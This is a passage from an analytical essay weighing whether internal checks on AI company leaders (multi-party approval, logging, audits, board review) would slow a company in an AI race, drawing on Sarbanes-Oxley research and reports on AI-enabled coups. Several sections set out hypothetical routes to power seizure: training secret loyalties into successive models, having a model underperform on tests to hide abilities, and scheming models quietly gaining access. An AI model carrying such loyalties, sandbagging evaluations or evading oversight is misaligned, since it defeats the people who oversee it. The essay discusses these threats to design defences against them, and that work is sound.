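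The fees are modest for a large company. According to GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company became subject to attestation, and then generally leveled off. GAO based this on 96 companies and warns that the sample does not represent all public companies. GAO also couldn't isolate internal costs, such as staff time and software. An older survey that GAO analyzed suggests that auditors' fees made up almost half the total cost of complying with Section 404.

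For comparison, Meta spent more than $219,000 a minute on capital expenditure in the second quarter of 2026. Meta's audit costs much more than a small company's, but larger companies tend to spend a smaller share of their revenue on audits. In the Act's early years, companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while companies worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents, according to an earlier GAO study cited by Fox News. The chief executive of Arcutis, a small drug company, told a House panel that auditor attestation had cost the company $11 million so far and had roughly doubled its auditor fees, Thomson Reuters reported.

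So the expense matters to a small challenger but hardly matters to Google or Meta. A pending proposal from the Securities and Exchange Commission would nonetheless give relief to some very large companies. The Center for Audit Quality, an auditors' trade body, reports that the Commission estimates the proposal would exempt about 60% of the companies that now need an auditor's attestation. Newly public companies of any size would also not count as large for their first five years, so one as big as Anthropic might go that long without attestation.

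Critics' more serious complaint is that the Act made companies timid. This bears on the freedom premise, that a leader's freedom is what makes a company fast, because a timid company could fall behind even if approvals caused no delay.

Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter's *Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking* compared listed American companies with British and Canadian ones from 1994 to 2006. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American companies cut their spending on capital and research relative to the others and held more cash. The changes were larger at companies that were big or spent heavily on research, and frontier AI companies fit both descriptions.

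In *SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation*, Gao and Zhang (2019) found a similar effect on inventions. Companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares were allowed to delay compliance with Section 404. Compared with them, companies that had to comply produced fewer patents, and their patents received fewer citations. This is probably the best measured evidence for the race side, because counting hours spent waiting would miss lost inventions.

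The evidence on the other side is also strong. Albuquerque and Zhu (2018), in *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?*, argue that earlier studies could not separate the Act's effects from those of other events at the time. They used Section 404's phase-in rules to compare small firms that had to comply against other firms, and found no fall in investment or other risk-taking. Bargeron and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes. *The chilling effect of Sarbanes-Oxley*, a published discussion of their paper, urges caution about all studies of this kind.

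Albuquerque and Zhu also argue that their result casts doubt on harm to large firms, because small firms should suffer most from the rules. That inference is weaker than their main finding, because Bargeron and colleagues saw the biggest changes at large firms. The main finding also doesn't refute Gao and Zhang, since a company could spend as much on research as before and still get fewer patents from it.

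It isn't obvious in advance whether controls will hinder innovation or help it. Strategic Finance's *Do Internal Controls Stifle Corporate Innovation* explains that they might hinder creativity by creating a bureaucracy, or help managers pick the most promising projects by producing better records.

Internal controls may have discouraged some innovation, but economists haven't settled how much. Gao and Zhang found that the loss of patents was greater at companies that were short of money or faced a high risk of lawsuits. Google isn't short of money, but the whole AI industry may face a high risk of lawsuits. All of these studies concern controls over financial reporting, and a check on the research itself could discourage more risk-taking than a check on the accounts.

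### Boards and training runs

A board's review of a training run can hold up the whole company. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the board reviews four runs a year, each review takes five days, and no run can start until its review is finished. If each review delays the company's schedule by the full five days, the company loses 20 days a year. The approval rule in the earlier example also took up about 20 days, but those were scattered hours of individual researchers' time, whereas these reviews delay the whole company's next models.

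The directors could instead read the plans while engineers are still preparing the data and testing the code. Only their last questions would then hold up the run, perhaps for a day each time, and the yearly delay would fall from 20 days to four. Most of the delay comes from starting the review late. But if the review starts early, the engineers may change the plan after the directors have read it, and the directors then have to look again or approve something they haven't seen.

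These figures include the time spent on reviews but not the time lost when the board refuses something. If the board stops a run for two months, scheduling can't recover that time. A defender of the race argument can fairly say that a board that stops anything will delay the company. The reply works for routine reviews, but whether a refusal is worth the delay depends on what the board prevented and how much the delay matters.

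The power to remove a chief executive doesn't slow a company on an ordinary day, because nobody has to wait for it. Using it can be very disruptive, as it was at OpenAI in November 2023. But boards seldom use this power, and the bigger drawback may be that a leader who fears dismissal avoids risks.

Bargeron and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on this. Rules that came with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made boards more independent, and had the most effect on companies that had lacked a majority of outside directors. After the Act, these companies increased their cash holdings more than other companies did, and the volatility of their share prices fell further. But their spending on capital and research did not change significantly more than other companies' spending did. If independent boards made these companies more cautious, the caution affected their finances more clearly than their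 investment, on which the race argument depends. This is weak evidence against the freedom premise, because the study has the same limits here as before.

### When AI does more of the research

The race side's best answer is that all these estimates will go out of date, because they count an hour people spend waiting as an hour of lost work. As AI does more of the research, each hour of waiting delays more work.

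If a researcher directs AI agents that together do 20 hours of human work every hour, and all of them stop while a request awaits approval, the three blocked hours a week in the earlier example would mean 60 hours of lost work. The agents might also make many more requests than people did.

Faster research also makes a check a larger part of the whole project. If a project takes 100 days of work followed by five days of human review, the review takes less than 5% of the total time. If AI cuts the work to ten days and the review still takes five, the review takes a third of the total. A rival that skips the review then finishes in ten days instead of 15.

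The same thing can happen to checks that used to run alongside other work. If directors need five days to read a plan and engineers need three weeks to prepare a run, the reading delays nothing. If AI agents prepare the run in a day, the engineers have to wait four days for the directors. In an early version of this problem, He and colleagues concluded that human attention and judgment become the bottleneck once AI makes it easy to write code. Applying their finding to checks on leaders is an inference, though a natural one.

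One response is to let AI do the checking as well. This works for many routine checks, but it is risky for checks on a leader, who may control the AI. Forethought, discussing a single project far ahead of all others, warns that the AI systems running an audit might have secret loyalties. An AI reviewer could sort and explain the requests, while a person outside the leader's control still gives the final consent.

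A company could also approve a whole project at once. For example, an approver could let a team's agents use a certain model for one purpose for a week, so the agents don't have to stop for every request. The time spent waiting for human approval would then depend on the number of projects, not the number of agents. But a broad permission gives the approver less control over what the agents do with it.

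Some steps will probably remain slow even when AI does most of the thinking. A large training run can occupy a company's chips for weeks, and directors can study the plan for the next run during that time.

The race side's answer is therefore strong against rules that make a person approve every request or read every line of code. It is much weaker against logs, yearly audits and the power to dismiss a chief executive, because none of these makes an AI agent wait.

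### Designing cheap checks early

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want strong checks, but they concede a good deal to the race side. They write that it seems difficult to design rules that robustly prevent AI-enabled coups without "significant costs to productivity and other objectives". They add that many of the security measures they recommend, such as dividing development between teams and having several people review the code, could reduce productivity or create legal risk. The claim that effective checks have no drawbacks therefore goes further than these researchers do.

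They conclude that companies should design efficient checks now. AI systems that could help with a coup could arrive quickly, which would leave little time to work out good rules. Efficient checks are also harder to remove. If a check slows work a lot, a leader who wants to seize power can remove it by complaining, truthfully, about the delay. If it barely slows work, the leader needs another excuse, and colleagues may become suspicious.

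One of their scenarios shows how this could happen. An AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers successfully argue that this would harm productivity. The system will therefore obey unethical but legal instructions, such as an instruction to put secret loyalties into the next generation of models. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the company decided how to train the system.

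Forethought therefore calls for research into security that causes little friction. It also suggests that companies try out rules against misuse on the early AI agents that help with their research, so that the rules are routine by the time the agents become more powerful.

The history of Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that people can make a check cheaper once they have some experience with it. The regulator of company auditors issued its standard for auditing internal controls in 2004, then revised it in 2007 to remove procedures it considered unnecessary. GAO reported in 2013 that attestation costs had fallen for companies of all sizes since 2004, though it doesn't say how much of the fall was due to the revision. The dates still support the advice to start early, because the revision took three years and an AI company whose research is speeding up may not have that long.

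### Publishing time to build against time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a measure meant to avoid slowing anyone down. For each new generation of models, a company would publish two durations. The time to build would run from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check would be how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review whose contents were fixed in advance.

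They don't claim that checking should take less time than building, or that the ratio measures safety, since a review's length doesn't show how good it is. They are more concerned with what they call review debt, which a company builds up when it trains or releases a new generation before anyone has properly assessed the problems found in the last one. So each company would also publish, in advance, a rule saying what reviewers must finish before the next important step.

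OpenAI's experience in 2026 illustrates the kind of delay they want to measure. Its engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic from AI agents in May but, even with full access to their own systems, did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

Rosenbacke and colleagues say that publication "does not itself require a laboratory to slow development", and that a company could start publishing next week without anyone's agreement. They accept that it would cost some money and expose the company to criticism. They treat binding stops separately because, as the race argument holds, a company that accepted one alone could fall behind its rivals. Those stops would take effect only after a set number of companies had signed up, so no company would have to stop alone.

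The claim that publication slows nobody is nearly right, because publishing a number takes very little time and the review can continue while the company works on something else. But a company that breaks a rule it has published has to explain itself in public, so its leader may choose to wait for the reviewers, which does slow the company. If the numbers never led a leader to change course, they would be of little use as a check.

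The two numbers might also help competitors. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that a company would be disclosing how it governs itself, not what its models can do. But if a company disclosed that it had cut its time to build from eight months to four, its rivals would know it had found a much faster method. The company could reduce this problem by publishing late or giving the exact figure only to an outside supervisor, though this would somewhat reduce public scrutiny.

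Until such a supervisor exists, each company would also do its own timekeeping, and Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to manipulate the numbers as soon as those numbers matter. They disclose that three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have an interest in the idea being adopted.

Even imperfect numbers would help with the dispute about speed. People who argue over how much time is lost by checking a frontier model now have to borrow evidence from accounting and ordinary software, or invent figures like the five-day board review above. The time to check would be a figure measured by the companies themselves.

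## The reply that checks apply mainly to misuse

According to this reply, the important checks only stop leaders from using the company's models for illegitimate ends. Leaders still choose the products, spend the money and set the pace. For example, a chief executive who needs a colleague's consent to open a guardrail-free model can still double the size of the next training run, hire 500 engineers or cancel a product without asking anyone. If the reply is right, even someone who thinks losing a month would be a disaster can accept these checks, because nothing they forbid would help the company win.

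Most of the material for this reply comes from Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. Besides checks on misuse, they want AI companies to have strong, independent boards with oversight authority, which is a check on strategy. The claim that checks on use matter most is therefore a reconstruction, and they would probably find it too narrow.

### How a leader could use AI to seize power

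People who seize power have so far needed many others to help them, or at least to stand aside. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how military coups work. The plotters capture a radio station and a few important buildings, announce that the generals support them, and wait. Soldiers want to be on the winning side, so if nobody contradicts the announcement, they go along with it, even if most of them dislike the new rulers. A small part of an army can therefore win, but the plotters still need that part to obey them and the rest of the country to keep working afterwards. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana whose leaders became so unpopular that they eventually handed power back.

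Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove both needs. One danger is an AI workforce loyal to a single person. Engineers at an AI company can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. If AI systems that obey the chief executive replace them, nobody is left who might resist in these ways. Forethought thinks a chief executive might easily demand such obedience inside a private company, which outsiders watch less closely than an army.

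The chief executive could extend their influence beyond the company by telling its obedient AI staff to train a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would train it into the generation after that, and eventually armies and government offices could be using models that secretly served one person. Davidson told AXRP that it would be enough for 10% of the systems to be loyal if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis, just as a small part of an army can win if the rest does not act.

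The leader could also gain sole access to powerful abilities. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and they will probably keep the strongest hacking and weapons-design abilities from the public for much longer. Ordinary employees might lose access too, while the chief executive demands unmonitored access, perhaps arguing that this saves time or reduces the company's legal liability. A leader with a secretly loyal model could also tell it to do badly on tests to hide its abilities from outsiders.

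In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, a company's AI systems replace all its employees and build a huge industrial base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break the company up, the chief executive has the robots make an army of tiny drones to neutralize key officials. This would require AI and robots far better than those of April 2025, when Forethought published the scenario. The early steps require much less, since a chief executive can demand unlogged access to a model today using only the authority of the job.

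Almost none of the misuse that checks target would help a company in a race. A secret loyalty doesn't make a model better at coding, and a model that does badly on tests doesn't attract customers. The exception is replacing staff with obedient AI systems, which may well help a company move faster. The threat begins with that step, so that is where misuse is hardest to distinguish from ordinary management.

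### What each control leaves free

The most direct control is a rule trained into the model itself. Anthropic has written a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. In it, the company asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." Anthropic's reasoning resembles Forethought's. Illegitimate power grabs have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the company wants Claude to act as one of the "many hands" that can refuse. Forethought also wants models to refuse to help anyone get around a company's security, insert secret loyalties into a model, or undermine a board's ability to oversee executives.

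A leader can use a model with these rules to plan a launch, cut a budget or work out how to beat Google. But a guardrail-free model doesn't follow them at all. The rules also limit only what the model itself does. Anthropic says that its absolute prohibitions restrict Claude's own actions and don't direct it to stop other people. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, says a model should default to inaction when two of the most basic rules conflict. Both companies have good reasons for this, since a model that intervened whenever it suspected a plot would be dangerous in other ways. Still, if Davidson is right about the 10%, a small group of loyal systems could succeed even if the rest refused to take part.

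Logging doesn't stop a leader from asking a model for anything, but it lets reviewers see the requests. Some misuse shows up only over many sessions, so Forethought wants reviewers to look for patterns. Comparing the log with a person's duties works well for an engineer. If someone who maintains billing software spends a weekend asking about military networks, the reviewer has reason to ask why. The comparison is less useful for a chief executive, whose job covers almost everything the company does.

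Multi-party approval closes the gap that model rules leave, because it controls who can use a model that has no rules. The leader still decides what the company trains and sells. But the approval does little if the leader can dismiss the second person for refusing. A company could also avoid training models without guardrails, as Forethought suggests, but its safety researchers may need such models.

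An independent audit for secret loyalties examines a finished model, and the auditors don't need an opinion on the company's plans. According to Forethought, they do need access to the model's internals and training data, and ideally to the training code and its change history. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that a backdoor makes a model do something covert when a particular trigger appears, while a secretly loyal model advances someone's interests wherever it gets the chance. Auditors therefore can't rely on finding a trigger, which is part of what makes the audit difficult.

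Under separation of duties, different teams control different stages of development, so no single team can insert a loyalty without giving another a chance to notice. Forethought wants human teams to keep this control even after AI can do all the work. The leader could still choose what those teams build but could not abolish them. This is a real limit on how leaders run a company, especially those who want to replace most of the staff to gain speed.

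Of these checks, fingerprints of model weights restrict a leader least. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a fingerprint is a short code, computed from the weights, that changes if they do. If a company takes the fingerprint immediately after training and keeps copies in several safe places, people can later check that nobody has tampered with the model. This check would miss a secret loyalty inserted during training, because the loyalty would already be in the weights when the company took the fingerprint. Forethought therefore also wants a team of testers to try to insert a secret loyalty and to gain unauthorized access to a model without guardrails, to see whether the controls work together.

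The race side is right that one of Forethought's proposals would restrict a company's strategy as well as misuse. To stop a few executives from having abilities that nobody else has, Forethought wants companies to share their strongest AI research systems with several teams of employees, auditors and outside evaluators. It also says that no small group should have far more computing power for this research than everyone else. A leader who put most of the company's chips behind a small, trusted team would break that rule, and every outside organization with access is another possible source of leaks to a rival.

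### What companies had adopted by late 2026

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October 2026, sets dated goals that cover several of these controls. One is an "eyes on everything" state, with a target date of 1 January 2027, in which Anthropic would keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and concerning behavior by insiders, whether human or AI. Dario Amodei is an insider, so the searches could in principle detect such behavior by him too. But the public goal doesn't mention top executives or specify who would be told about a finding that concerned one. Anthropic removes some details from the public version, so it may have addressed this in the full text, which it gives to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

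By October, Anthropic had gone beyond simple fingerprints and built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all the text that passes through its models internally, which has already caught one harmless glitch. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of earlier targets, the aim is to catch sophisticated attackers who modify a model after training, perhaps to make it serve their own goals. The same check would expose a chief executive who swapped in an altered model, unless the chief executive also controlled the signing.

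Anthropic's commitment on audits was looser. Its February 2026 goal covered internal models as well as public ones, including much more capable models that do large-scale research by themselves, but its Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use before an audit is complete. That suits the race argument, because research doesn't have to wait for the audit. It also gives a secretly loyal model time to work on its successor, which is how Forethought expects such loyalties to spread.

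Neither customers nor messages from OpenAI itself can override the most basic rules in OpenAI's *Model Spec*. The company also promises that its models should never facilitate mass surveillance, "across all deployments". But it describes the document as setting out how the models behind its products should act, so the rules may not cover a version that only its own staff use. A chief executive who can have a model retrained also doesn't need to override its rules with a message. In a 2026 article about the document, OpenAI points out that some of its promises concern what the company itself does, such as never using hidden instructions in ChatGPT to make the model less objective on purpose. This protects ChatGPT's users from the company, but it does little to limit what an executive does with a private copy.

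Anthropic's rule for its models is the commitment that most clearly applies to a company's leaders, since a request from "Anthropic itself" includes one from its chief executive. The others mostly address different dangers, as does the White House Accord. For example, the policy framework that Anthropic recommends to governments prioritizes biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make these worse. A developer's own leaders could cause some of those harms, but the framework doesn't list their misuse of the models as a separate risk.

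### Four cases on the boundary

The reply depends on whether people can tell misuse from strategy. Anthropic's constitution offers questions for judging whether a use of power is legitimate, and they apply to executives as well as models. Does the person gain power by methods that people widely accept as fair, or by fraud, coercion or getting around legal limits? Can elections, courts, the press or other institutions still check that power, and does the person act openly?

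Suppose a chief executive uses an unreleased model to lobby against a bill. Having the model draft a letter that the company signs is ordinary business, but having it invent 10,000 voters who write to their senators is fraud, and therefore misuse. A harder case is one where the model honestly works out which argument will move each senator, and does it much better than any lobbyist could. The method is legal and the company may even disclose it, but the company's opponents have nothing comparable. Forethought says that there is no sharp line between some misuse related to coups and legal activities like lobbying, and that a leading company might lobby for restrictions on its competitors to extend its lead. Whether such lobbying counts as misuse is disputed, and requiring a second signature wouldn't settle the question. Forethought's general answer is to share such abilities widely or, failing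 that, to let several trusted outsiders see how the company uses them.

In another case, a company's new model turns out to be far better at hacking than anyone expected, and the chief executive doesn't tell the board. The directors are not a rival, so protecting the company's lead doesn't justify keeping this from them. If the executive tells the model to hide its ability in tests, or uses it to write misleading reports for the directors, this is misuse, because the executive is using the model to escape oversight. But if the executive just keeps quiet, checking how the model is used won't reveal this, even though the board can't oversee an ability it doesn't know about. The company needs a rule that staff report such results directly to the directors, which is a check on strategy. The rule forces a disclosure but leaves the leader free to decide what to do next, so it should barely slow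 the company in a race.

A leader who orders a rushed training run is making a strategic decision, even if it is a terrible one. The leader isn't deceiving anyone or gaining power unfairly, and the board can still object if it has the authority. The case changes only if the leader uses the hurry as an excuse to skip the controls on misuse. If the leader cancels the code review and the audit to save a week, a secret loyalty could get into the model unnoticed. A company can guard against this by letting the leader choose the date of the run but not waive those steps.

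The last case is a model fine-tuned for a defense contract. Whether to work with the military is a strategic decision, and leaders have made different choices. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon, while Anthropic, which had not reached a similar deal, faced a declaration that it was a "supply chain risk". Letting any employee veto such contracts would limit how the leader runs the company. But the work may require a model that refuses much less than the public version, and a spare copy would give a plotter what they need. Requiring multi-party approval for every copy seems reasonable here, and the leader could still take the contract.

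A government contract is harder to classify when the customer asks for a model that obeys one official. If the company secretly makes the model loyal to its own chief executive, that is misuse, and the government has good reason to look for it. The Foundation for American Innovation names the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing center among the bodies that should. Loyalty to a president's private interests is less likely to be detected, because the agencies that could find it belong to the president's own branch of government. The company's leader gains little personal power from this contract, may be acting legally, and may face heavy pressure to sign. Defining misuse as something insiders do for themselves would therefore exclude it. Forethought proposes writing limits into the contract, which neither side can change alone, and giving the company enough bargaining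 power to refuse especially dangerous uses.

These cases weaken the claim that the important checks never affect strategy, but each includes acts that are clearly misuse. Nobody needs to fake voters, hide a model's abilities from directors or plant a loyalty in a military system to beat a rival. A company could forbid those acts now and leave the disputed cases to its board.

### Honest leaders and opportunists

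An honest chief executive may find these controls insulting, because someone has to approve what they open and a reviewer reads what they ask, as if the company expected a crime. A founder who has spent ten years building the company might reasonably resent that suspicion.

Forethought's best answer is that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who have no plan but might act if they had an easy chance. A chief executive who already has private access to a model without guardrails could start using it after one bad week, perhaps when a regulator threatens the company, but one who would first have to persuade a colleague may never begin. Forethought thinks such controls might prevent most coup attempts, even if determined people could remove them. It has no data for this, and none could exist yet, but the reasoning doesn't require anyone to think badly of a particular leader.

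Controls also protect honest leaders from suspicion. If a senator's emails leak and a rival hints that an AI company's chief executive stole them, a complete log can show that the chief executive never asked a model to do it. Without one, the chief executive can only deny it. But the log would also contain the company's plans, so a hostile reviewer or a foreign spy could learn a lot from it. The company could keep the log sealed and let reviewers open only entries flagged by software.

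Leaders also have a selfish reason to accept the controls. None of them knows who will lead the industry when AI becomes powerful enough to help with a coup. Musk feared in 2016 that it would be Google's DeepMind, and the other founders of OpenAI came to fear that it could be Musk. A leader who might end up under someone else's power gains from rules that bind all of them, just as a political party out of office gains from limits on the government. But this is a reason to accept common rules, and a much weaker reason to accept controls that rivals don't have.

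### Removing the controls

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these controls on the way to seizing power, but replies that removing them is difficult and risky. Other powerful people who benefit from a control may resist, a government contract can't be changed without the government's agreement, and colleagues may notice that the logs have stopped.

How well this works depends on the control. Model rules are easy to rewrite. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* says that Anthropic's document doesn't address who is in charge of changing it or who must approve a change, though the essay also says it's too early to make changes difficult. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the constitution as a tool for shaping a model, not a binding statement of the company's beliefs or a source of legal liability. So nobody could sue Anthropic's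 leaders under the constitution for weakening its rule about illegitimate power.

People would probably notice if Anthropic weakened its model's rules, but perhaps not quickly. Anthropic promises to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version, even if it uses that model only internally. That may be soon enough for customers, but if AI is doing most of the research, a model with weaker rules could train a successor in that time.

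Anthropic's own record shows why leaders may face few consequences for removing a check, even when outsiders can see the removal. The company used to check a sample of its training data against the constitution. In October 2026 it publicly announced that it no longer did so routinely, because the check had found only problems that its other reviews were already catching. That is a sensible reason. But a check that deters people also finds nothing, so a leader with bad intentions could give the same explanation for switching off a log. Outsiders could see that the check was gone but not tell whether it mattered.

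A better safeguard is to require a board committee or an outside body to approve any change to the logs, the approval rule or the audits. This is formally a check on strategy, since someone could overrule the leader, but it is a very narrow one, because the committee would have no say over products, spending or training runs. The reply needs at least this safeguard. At SpaceX or Meta, the committee would also need protection from the founder's votes, or the founder could replace it.

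### Recklessness

The strongest objection to this reply is that none of the controls on misuse would stop a well-meaning leader from releasing a dangerous model. A chief executive who sincerely wants to help humanity may log every request and welcome the auditors, then skip testing that would have taken another month and release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

A company could also lose control of a model it hasn't released. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their own models internally, treats loss of control as a core threat separate from misuse by people. A company might unknowingly let a scheming model, which secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, automate its AI research. Such a model could gain more and more access undetected, and the company's leader would gain nothing from this and might be the first person harmed.

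Controls on misuse also happen to give some protection against misaligned AI. An auditor looking for a loyalty that someone planted may find a hidden goal that nobody intended, and separate human teams may notice a model behaving strangely. But if the auditor reports that a model may be scheming and the leader decides to use it anyway because a rival is two months behind, only someone with power over strategy can stop the leader. This matters even to people who fear coups most, because in Forethought's own threat model a leader might attempt a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and lose power to them afterwards.

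Someone who makes this reply can fairly say that it was never meant to cover recklessness. But then it shows only that a company can guard against a leader's worst abuses and still let that leader race. A person who thinks recklessness is the greater danger will also want someone to have the power to delay a release or stop a training run, and the reply doesn't answer the race argument against those powers.

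## The reply that checks matter most when the stakes are highest

A board that can stop a training run may one day do so, and the company will then lose time. Defenders of that power have to admit this, and can't claim that the power only restricts misuse. They can still reply that the race argument assumes AI will become extremely powerful, which would also make whoever controls it dangerous. If a two-month lead could decide which country dominates the world, the leader of the winning company might be able to dominate that country. If AI is too weak for this, falling behind for a while is no disaster, and the company can wait for its board.

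The reply is attractive because its main premise comes from the race argument. But so far it shows only that both dangers are large. Whether a check is worth having also depends on how much it changes each danger.

### Weighing misuse against losing

A check lowers the chance that a leader misuses the company's AI. If it slows the company, it also lowers the chance of winning the race. It is worth having if:

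**fall in the chance of misuse × harm of misuse > fall in the chance of winning × harm of losing**

Suppose a leader has a 4% chance of seizing power with the company's models, and a check would reduce this to 2% (these figures are invented). The check also slows the company enough to lower its chance of winning the race by one percentage point. If a seizure of power and losing the race would be equally bad, the check is worth having, because it lowers the chance of the first by two points and raises the chance of the second by only one. If losing would be twice as bad, the check does as much harm as good. If losing would be five times as bad, the check does more good than harm only if it lowers the chance of winning by less than 0.4 points.

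Suppose AI turns out to be more powerful than anyone expected, so that both harms are ten times as large. Both sides of the inequality grow tenfold, so the answer stays the same, although a wrong answer does more harm. Higher stakes alone are therefore no argument for or against checks. A leader who says that too much is at stake for red tape makes the same mistake as someone who says that high stakes alone justify checks.

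High stakes alone can, however, justify a check that costs money but doesn't slow the company down, because audit fees and reviewers' salaries don't grow with the power of the models. A company that makes a harmless chatbot might reasonably refuse to spend $5 million a year on watching its chief executive, but the same sum is trivial if the models could help overthrow a government. Logs and yearly audits cause almost no delay. A board's power to stop a training run does cause delay, so its defenders need a further premise.

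Whether the check is worth having also depends on who would win the race instead. If the company loses to another American company, the harm may be small. If that harm is a tenth of the harm of misuse, the check is worth having even if it lowers the company's chance of winning by five percentage points. Losing to China might be five times as bad as misuse, but a month's delay at one company hardly changes which country wins. If the delay lowers the American chance by 0.1 points, the check is still clearly worth having. It is not worth having when losing would be terrible and the delay changes who wins, which is more likely if a rule slows every American company or if one company is far ahead of the rest. However, a rule for every company would also lower the chance of misuse at all of them.

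Leaders are poorly placed to estimate these numbers themselves. A chief executive who is sure of their own good intentions will put the chance of misuse at zero and conclude that no check is worth even a day's delay. Directors can't see those intentions, so they have to consider what people in that position might do.

### Growing opportunities for misuse

The reply becomes stronger if the chance of misuse rises as models improve. Even the most ambitious chief executive could not have overthrown a government with the chatbots of 2023. If the chance of a successful coup was 0.1% then, a check that halved it would have reduced the risk by only 0.05 percentage points, too little to justify a one-point drop in the chance of winning. If better models raise the chance of a coup to 4%, with no change in the leader's character, the same check reduces it by two points.

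*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a paper from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describes how this opportunity could grow. It warns that people inside a company could use a model to accumulate power, and that the company could lose control of the model. It distinguishes companies that open an unreleased model to all staff, to selected teams, or only to a small group of leaders. In the most restrictive case, only the chief executive has access. A race pushes companies to give fewer people access because they fear leaks. Fewer people then know what the model can do or what anyone uses it for.

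In one of Apollo's hypothetical cases, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next model. They start using it for their own ends, whether deliberately or by gradually stretching the purposes they began with. Unlike ordinary corporate abuse, this might leave no paper trail.

A system prompt is a standing instruction that a model receives before each request. An employee who can write one freely could tell the model always to serve that employee's interests. Apollo mentions a report, apparently confirmed by an engineer at Musk's company xAI, that Grok 3's system prompt at one point told the model to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. This doesn't show that Musk asked for the instruction. Outsiders learned about it in a public product, but they would be much less likely to find a similar instruction in a model that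 only executives use.

The race side can again argue that a delay sets a company back further as AI does more of the research, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* itself gives an example. Suppose the efficiency of AI training methods now triples every year, and AI researchers raise that to ninefold. Efficiency would then triple every six months, so a one-month pause would lose the company two months of progress at the old pace. If a check therefore lowered the company's chance of winning by three percentage points instead of one, while still lowering the chance of misuse by two, it would do more harm than good even if losing the race and misuse were equally harmful.

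Nobody has measured either of these changes. The race side's answer is a serious objection to a board's power to stop a training run. It is a much weaker objection to requiring several parties to approve a chief executive's private access to a model without guardrails, because that requirement delays little of the research and the danger it guards against grows with each new model.

### Weaker restraints from outside

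A check inside the company also becomes more valuable if courts, regulators and employees can no longer restrain its leader. Suppose 8% of leaders would attempt to seize power and these restraints would defeat three attempts in four, so 2% would succeed. An internal check that halves the number of attempts would lower the share who succeed from 2% to 1%. If the other restraints stopped working, the same check would lower it from 8% to 4%, a reduction four times as large.

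Apollo gives two reasons to expect them to weaken. The first is that outsiders may not notice what is happening. Governments can see a company build data centers or buy chips, but a company that used AI to improve its software might advance very quickly without doing either. Companies also keep models to themselves for a while. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and finished its Voice Engine in late 2022 but made it available only in early 2024. The company described that delay as caution, which Apollo commends, but such delays also mean that outsiders could learn about a dangerous ability long after insiders had begun to use it.

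Second, outsiders who do notice may be unable to act in time. Regulators usually change their rules slowly, after something has gone wrong, while a company run largely by AI could make decisions faster than regulators could investigate them. Employees lose their leverage once the company hardly needs them, and the company could train its AI systems not to strike. Governments might come to depend on the company for intelligence analysis or military planning, which would make them reluctant to confront it.

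This is a forecast, and Apollo's researchers acknowledge that the public knows little about how companies use their own models. Governments could also strengthen outside checks before the danger arrives. *AI Behind Closed Doors* reviews more than 20 enacted and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union, and finds that many could be read to cover a company's internal use of AI. The EU's AI Act, for instance, covers a system that a provider supplies "for own use". Rules in other industries already apply before a product goes on general sale. An American manufacturer that wants to test-market a new chemical must first show the Environmental Protection Agency that the chemical won't pose an unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must then keep to the quantity and the number of people exposed that it declared.

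But a defender of the race argument can't easily rely on this answer, because an inspector who examines a model before the company may use it is also a check, and probably a slower one than a colleague's signature. Apollo proposes both external and internal checks. It wants companies to share information about internal models with government agencies, and to set up a team and an oversight board to supervise how their own staff use those models.

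### Harm that nobody can undo

A court can order a chief executive who steals from the company to repay it, but there may be no independent court left if a chief executive takes over the government with an AI workforce that doesn't depend on anyone else's cooperation.

When the harm from misuse would be permanent, different checks are useful, though misuse is no more likely. A log can't reverse the harm, so a company also needs some checks that work beforehand, such as multi-party approval. Permanence is also a reason to add checks early, because a company can drop a rule that proves too slow, but nobody can impose one on a leader who has already escaped control.

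Supporters of the race argument can reply that losing may be permanent too. If the first country to build self-improving AI could never be caught, a month's delay now could never be made up, and permanence would favor neither side of the argument, just as the size of the stakes favored neither. That is a fair answer for anyone who believes in such a lead. But if losing would be terrible because someone else would hold power that nobody could check, it would be harmful for much the same reason as misuse, as Musk's co-founders at OpenAI recognized in 2017.

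### A race for democracy

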